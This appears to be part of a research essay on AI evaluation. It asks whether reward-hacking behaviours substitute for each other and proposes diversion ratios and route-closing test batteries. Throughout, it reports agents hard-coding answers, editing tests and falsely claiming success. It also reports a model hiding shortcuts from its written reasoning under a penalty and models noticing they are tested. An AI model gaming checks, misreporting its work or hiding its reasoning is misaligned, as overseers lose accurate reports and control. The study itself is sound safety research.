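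An evaluator could try to remove the shared cause by comparing models of equal capability. This would help only if the capability score were accurate, and it would not remove the effect of safety training. Fitting a general factor and examining the residuals doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the table's example, one factor reproduces the positive correlations perfectly, so no residuals are negative. If only some pairs of behaviors competed, their residuals might stand out, but 24 models are too few to measure them precisely.

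### Differences between models and changes within a model

None of these results tests for substitution, though the positive manifold and the residual checks come closest. Petrova and Burden's correlations show that competition doesn't dominate the differences between models in their scenarios, but it could still be present. Zhang and colleagues found no general sign of competition, with residual correlations averaging 0.027 between prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 between prompts in different ones. But they had no reason to expect any, since complying with a request about weapons doesn't satisfy a separate request about drugs. The extra factors in the other studies, and the inverse relationship between refusal and over-refusal, are not evidence for or against substitution.

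All these analyses compare different models, whereas substitution is something that one model does when its circumstances change. The two can point in opposite directions, as they did for lateness and absence. Suppose four models each attempt an impossible programming task 100 times and never use both methods of cheating in the same run:

| Model | Runs with hard-coding | Runs with an altered test file | Correlation across the model's own runs |
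|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | −0.67 |
| B | 30 | 30 | −0.43 |
| C | 10 | 10 | −0.11 |
| D | 5 | 5 | −0.05 |

Across the four models, the two rates have a correlation of 1 because some models cheat more than others by either method. A factor analysis of the rates would not detect the competition between the methods, because it would use only the first two columns.

A negative correlation between models can be just as misleading, because it may come from fixed habits that differ from model to model.

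Published data mostly can't fill this gap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based their factor analysis on one response per model and item. They retested some models on part of the items, but scored each response only as a pass or a fail. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to every prompt but recorded whether each was safe, not which of several routes the model took. A useful dataset would record which routes the model took in every run of the same task, as Ozer and Nti did for two ways of cheating. Even then, a negative correlation between two behaviors within one model might only mean that the model can't do both at once. An evaluator has to block one behavior to find out whether the other replaces it.

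## Experiments that tell substitution from unrelated behavior

In the example with 120 agents, 20 hard-code answers, 20 alter the test file, 20 falsely report success and 60 do none of these. One goal that can be reached in three ways would produce those numbers, but so would three different goals, if each agent has at most one of them. Some agents might want to pass every visible test, some might want the tests to match their own reading of the task, and some might want to give the user good news. Both explanations imply the same table, so no correlation or factor analysis calculated from it can tell them apart.

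An experiment can tell substitution from unrelated behavior. Suppose the evaluator locks the test file, which 20 of the 60 misbehaving agents would have altered. If all 60 want credit and can use any route to get it, those 20 switch to another route, and 60 agents still misbehave. If the agents have three different goals, hard-coding doesn't help the 20 that wanted to correct the tests, so only 40 agents misbehave.

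| Explanation | Hard-code | Report falsely | Total still misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, and every agent can switch (equally to each route) | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Three rival goals | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| One goal, but each agent knows only its usual route | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A total of 60 is strong evidence against rival goals, but a total of 40 is harder to interpret, because an agent may want credit and have no other way to get it.

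Some researchers already favor the first row. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey how models get high scores without doing what people wanted. They point out that a simple scoring system gives many different behaviors the same score, and propose that separate tricks are instances of one general strategy of satisfying the scorer. Closing routes is a way to test this hypothesis, which concerns the same kind of goal as the example.

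### Diversion ratios

Real results will usually fall somewhere between 40 and 60. Economists who study mergers have a measure for this, the diversion ratio, which tells them how many of a product's lost customers go to a particular rival. For behaviors, it is the share of the use lost by a blocked behavior that moves to a given alternative:

diversion ratio from i to j = increase in behavior j / decrease in behavior i

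Suppose 20 agents can no longer use the test file to misbehave, and 12 of them switch to hard-coding, 5 switch to false reports and 3 stop misbehaving. The diversion ratio is 12/20 = 0.60 to hard-coding and 5/20 = 0.25 to false reports. The remaining 0.15 goes to neither, and 57 of the original 60 agents still misbehave. If the three behaviors came from three rival goals, both ratios would be zero.

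Even 20 agents are enough to reject that explanation here, since the 95% confidence interval for the share that switched (17 of 20) runs from about 0.62 to 0.97. But 20 agents are too few to show that hard-coding is the closer substitute. If both alternatives were equally attractive, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would happen about one time in seven.

A diversion ratio can also be negative. If some agents make false reports only to hide that they altered a test file, locking the file removes their reason to lie. If locking it prevents 20 cases of tampering and false reports fall from 10 to 6, the ratio is −4/20 = −0.2, which means the two behaviors are complements.

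An evaluator with one agent has to detect substitution by comparing rates between conditions, which takes far more runs than detecting that the agent sometimes cheats. In the earlier example of the two-stage choice model, locking the file cut tampering from 20 runs in 100 to none and raised hard-coding from 30 to 45, a diversion ratio of 0.75. But with 100 runs in each condition, the 95% margin of error on that increase of 15 is about 13, so the ratio could be anything from 0.1 to 1.4. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the range narrows to between 0.54 and 0.96.

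### A battery built to detect substitution

An ordinary test battery offers each system whatever routes the tasks happen to have. To calculate diversion ratios, the evaluator has to decide which routes are open in each run. Three routes can be open or closed in eight combinations:

| Routes open | Combinations | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | Which route the system prefers |
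| Two | 3 | Where its use goes when one route closes |
| One | 3 | Whether it uses that route when it has no other |
| None | 1 | How often it tries anyway or triggers a test by accident |

The evaluator should assign these combinations at random, using the same tasks in each. Otherwise the tasks with locked files might also be the harder ones. With 100 runs per combination, testing one agent takes 800 runs. Adding a version of each route that works but takes more effort gives 27 combinations and 2,700 runs. That number is large but not unrealistic, since Järviniemi and colleagues averaged more than 26,000 runs per model.

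The effort that tampering takes is worth varying. If hard-coding gradually increases with that effort, the evaluator can compare the choice model with a curve rather than a single before-and-after difference. Extra effort may also look less like a trap than a locked file does.

The agent has to know that a route no longer works. If it thinks the old route still works, it has no reason to try another, so its diversion ratio would be zero whatever its goal. For example, the evaluator can close off false reports by telling the agent that a script alone determines the grade.

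Finally, the battery needs control behaviors that don't serve the goal, such as inventing a detail in notes that nobody will grade. If locking the test file makes an agent do more of everything, including the controls, the agent isn't just switching to another way of getting credit. A control can also be the same act in a setting where it has no payoff. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), a model sorted a user's emails, one of which suggested replacing the model with a better email assistant. In the control version, the message suggested replacing the user's Slack assistant instead. The researchers counted only the difference in how often the model told the user to ignore each message, which leaves out any general tendency to treat such suggestions as junk.

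*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends including much the same information in published reports. A report should state whether the system could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behavior persisted after the loophole was closed.

### Scenarios with only one route

The scenarios with one open route can turn the negative correlations positive, because an agent never has to choose between routes in the same run. If all 60 goal-holders can use any route, each hard-codes when only hard-coding works, alters the tests when only that works, and so on. The correlation between behaviors measured in separate scenarios is then 1 instead of −0.2.

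The result holds with some noise. If goal-holders use the open route 90% of the time, the other agents trigger each test by accident 5% of the time, and the evaluator scores one run per scenario, the correlations are about 0.72 and Cronbach's alpha is 0.89. A one-factor model fits these scores, even though it would not fit the same agents' scores if all three routes were open at once.

This method fails if each agent has learned only one route. An agent that can only hard-code scores zero in the other two scenarios, and the correlations stay at −0.2. However, a few flexible agents are enough to make the correlations positive. If 12 of the 60 goal-holders can use any route and the other 48 are split equally among three fixed routes, the correlation is +0.25. With 30 flexible agents, it is +0.63.

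Positive correlations in these scenarios don't show that most systems can switch between behaviors. They don't establish a single goal either, because a skilled system might exploit whatever it finds for a different reason each time. If the correlations stay negative, the evaluator still has to determine whether the behaviors come from three rival goals or from one goal with three fixed habits.

The guarantee of full credit suggested earlier can help with that. With full credit guaranteed, an agent that wants only credit has no use for its habit, however fixed, while an agent that alters tests because it thinks they are wrong should keep altering them. A deeply ingrained habit might continue anyway, so a fall in all three behaviors, like the one free rewards generally produced in the response-class experiments, would be more informative than no change.

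### Closing one exploit and counting the others

Several studies of AI systems have closed an exploit, but they mostly report total cheating afterward, not how much the use of each remaining exploit increased.

On 349 impossible programming tasks, Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could read and edit the tests, agents that could only read them, and agents that could not see them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to near zero, since most ways of cheating depend on knowing what the tests check. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from cheating by editing them but left other ways to cheat, so comparing this condition with full access can tell substitution from unrelated behavior.

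Claude Opus 4.1 is the most interesting case because it relied so heavily on editing the tests, which read-only access prevents. It cheated on about 50% of the tasks with contradictory tests, and at least 79% of that cheating was test editing. With read-only tests, its cheating rate should have fallen to roughly 10% if it never switched to another method, and stayed near 50% if it always did. Zhong and colleagues report that read-only tests were particularly effective against this model, which suggests that it mostly didn't switch. Across models, however, read-only tests didn't eliminate special-casing and other ways of cheating.

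In the read-only condition, the researchers undid any changes to the tests before grading. An agent that kept trying to edit the tests would therefore look the same in the results as one that had given up cheating, perhaps because it never cared much about credit.

Zhong and colleagues also tried adding an option instead of removing one, by letting agents stop and flag a task for a human if they found an error in it. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. An agent determined to get credit should rarely choose an option that earns none, so the large drops suggest that much of the cheating came from having no acceptable way to stop. But flagging a task ended the run immediately, so these agents also had fewer chances to cheat later.

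Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, provides the closest thing to a test with several closures. The benchmark gives agents long tasks in data processing, log analysis and similar work, and unlike the impossible programming tasks, these have honest solutions. Thaman tested 13 models, then added four protections separately and together:

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
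| Randomized intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Reduced access to files | 4.1% |
| Stricter boundaries around the grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Each protection reduced the total by between 20% and 41.5%. If the models had switched freely between exploits, the total would have stayed close to 6.5% until the last weakness was closed.

The size of the combined effect is also evidence against switching. The reductions from the four protections used separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, but all four together achieved a reduction of only 5.7. Switching would tend to make the combined reduction larger than the sum, because each protection used alone would push some exploitation toward weaknesses that were still open. The combined reduction was probably smaller because two or more protections blocked the same exploit. This overlap could still hide some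 switching, which only separate counts for each exploit under each protection could reveal.

These agents could also solve the tasks honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 took its answers from material meant for the grader. When Thaman removed that material, the agent solved the task honestly. With all four protections in place, the overall success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. Honest work also earns credit, so we'd expect a switch to it both from an agent that wants credit and from one that wants to do the task and sees the exploit as a convenient shortcut. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to block honest solutions too or make them harder.

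Thaman did the second of these, using harder versions of the tasks that kept the same exploits but required more honest work. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose in all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% in o3 and from zero to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is good evidence that cheating and honest work are substitutes, though it doesn't show that one kind of cheating replaces another. Longer tasks also give an agent more occasions to cheat, which may explain part of the increase.

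Zhong and colleagues found that their agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. This is consistent with the point above because honest work couldn't succeed on any of those tasks. A harder task only made cheating more laborious, since an agent may need to understand a large body of code even to take a shortcut.

### Exploits that replace one another during training

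Training offers a more dramatic picture. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with another AI model as the judge. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Before training, they calculated each one's exposure, the number of rewarded uses to expect per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of that kind × share the judge accepts

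If a worthless answer makes up 2% of the 256 responses in each step and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is about 3.1. In all 12 main runs in which the model came to exploit the judge, the answer with the highest exposure took over first.

In four further runs, the researchers used a rule to block one kind of answer, as a developer might when fixing a flaw. Every run produced a different exploit, and predictions recorded in advance were correct in three of the four. Predictions based only on what the judge accepted were wrong every time. So blocking one exploit redirected the training to another, fairly predictable one.

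This alone does not show that the model had a goal. A second exploit can spread after a few chance uses earn a reward, even if nothing in the model connects it to the first. The researchers had also planted these answers in the model's earlier training data, and in three comparison runs without planted answers, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. One exploit can also replace another when neither is blocked. This happened in three of six runs with only two planted answers and no block, because the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first.

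In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to earn high scores in 72 simulated institutions, such as financial or medical regulators. Whenever the model found a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it, and the model then looked for others. In the simulations based on real regulations, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that lawmakers later closed.

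That result shows persistent searching under training, but the training gave extra reward for beating the previous best score. Counting new loopholes would also overstate the amount of substitution, because some are the same strategy reworded to satisfy a new rule. Liu and colleagues found that added rules often blocked only a superficial version of an exploit and left its underlying mechanism in place.

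*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar pattern on programming tasks. Models first tried to earn rewards by rewriting the tests, but most of these attempts failed. They then tried honest solutions, and when those didn't earn enough either, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that worked. An evaluator who compared only the first two stages would see the models switch from cheating to honest work. An evaluator who compared the first and last stages would see two different exploits, unless they classified both as altering the tests.

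Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon are harder to classify. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

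Silent shortcuts replaced open ones only in a loose sense, since they seem to have increased by more than open ones decreased. Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run. If that reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. About 11 of the first 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the later 126, so silent shortcuts rose by 35 while open ones fell by only 9, from 89 to 80. The much larger fall in the terminology may mean that the model also discussed the remaining open shortcuts more briefly.

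More importantly, a shortcut is the same route to the reward whether or not the model mentions it. The penalty led the model to mention the shortcut less often. This is mainly a change in reporting, so it gives no evidence that different shortcuts serve a common goal. But it does show how a battery could mislead an evaluator. Counting only admitted shortcuts would have shown an improvement, even though the model was probably taking more shortcuts overall.

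### Steering one kind of sycophancy

Behaviors that share a name may have little to do with one another. Sycophancy, for example, can mean agreeing with a user's mistakes or flattering the user. If both came from a goal of pleasing people, we might expect strengthening that goal to increase both, or blocking one behavior to increase the other.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether the two behaviors can change separately. They gave models simple arithmetic and factual questions along with a user's claim about the answer, and used only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. For each behavior, they averaged the model's internal activity over responses that showed it and over responses that didn't, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. Steering adds or subtracts this direction while the model is running,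 which makes the behavior more or less common.

Steering a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model toward sycophantic agreement greatly increased its agreement with false claims but barely changed its praise or its agreement with true claims. Steering toward praise had little effect on either kind of agreement. The same pattern appeared in two smaller models. In early layers of the Qwen model, the steering directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout.

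This is strong evidence that no single internal switch controls everything people call sycophancy. It is weaker evidence against substitution, because the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims, so that behavior could hardly fall when the researchers increased praise. Steering the model away from genuine agreement is a better test, because that behavior started at its maximum and could fall. If agreement and praise were alternative ways of pleasing the user, suppressing agreement should have increased praise, but praise hardly changed.

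Agreement and flattery could still serve a common goal. Steering may affect only the mechanism that produces one behavior, after an earlier process has determined whether the model tries to please the user. Its effects would then be weak evidence about the goal behind that behavior. An evaluator could check this by varying how much the user's approval matters in the task and measuring both behaviors. On the existing evidence, though, the simpler conclusion is that agreement and flattery are separate tendencies, and a test battery shouldn't treat them as routes to one goal just because they have the same label.

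### Other reasons the counts might change

A conspicuously locked file could alert a model that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes say they are in a test. If a suspicious agent then stops misbehaving, its diversion ratios will be zero even if it would have switched to another form of misbehavior in ordinary use. To check for this, the evaluator can lock a file that has nothing to do with the grade. If cheating falls just as much, the agent is reacting to the restriction itself rather than to the loss of a particular way to cheat.

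Lack of skill also produces a ratio of zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in complicated settings to exploit them. An evaluator can measure the necessary skills separately by assigning legitimate work that requires them. In the example with 20 agents, suppose the three that stopped turn out to be unable to use either alternative. Then all 17 agents that could switch did so, and the share that switched rises from 0.85 to 1. The figure of 0.85 describes what happens when somebody closes the route today, while the figure of 1 is a better guide to the agents' goals and to what they might do once they become more capable.

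The opposite error is to mistake a general rise in misbehavior for substitution. Reasoning training increased exploitation by 32% to 170% in the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, and on average it did so in seven of their eight settings. A developer who closed one exploit and continued reasoning training might see the model use other exploits more and conclude that it had switched to them, when their use would have increased anyway. To tell the difference, the developer would need to compare the model with a second copy trained for just as long with the exploit still open.

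Control behaviors provide a similar check when nobody is training the model. Suppose locking the test file raises hard-coding from 30 runs in 100 to 45, and a control behavior from 4 to 6. Both have increased by half, so a general increase explains the result as well as substitution does. If the control stays at 4, the case for substitution is much stronger. Measuring a control this rare properly would take thousands of runs.
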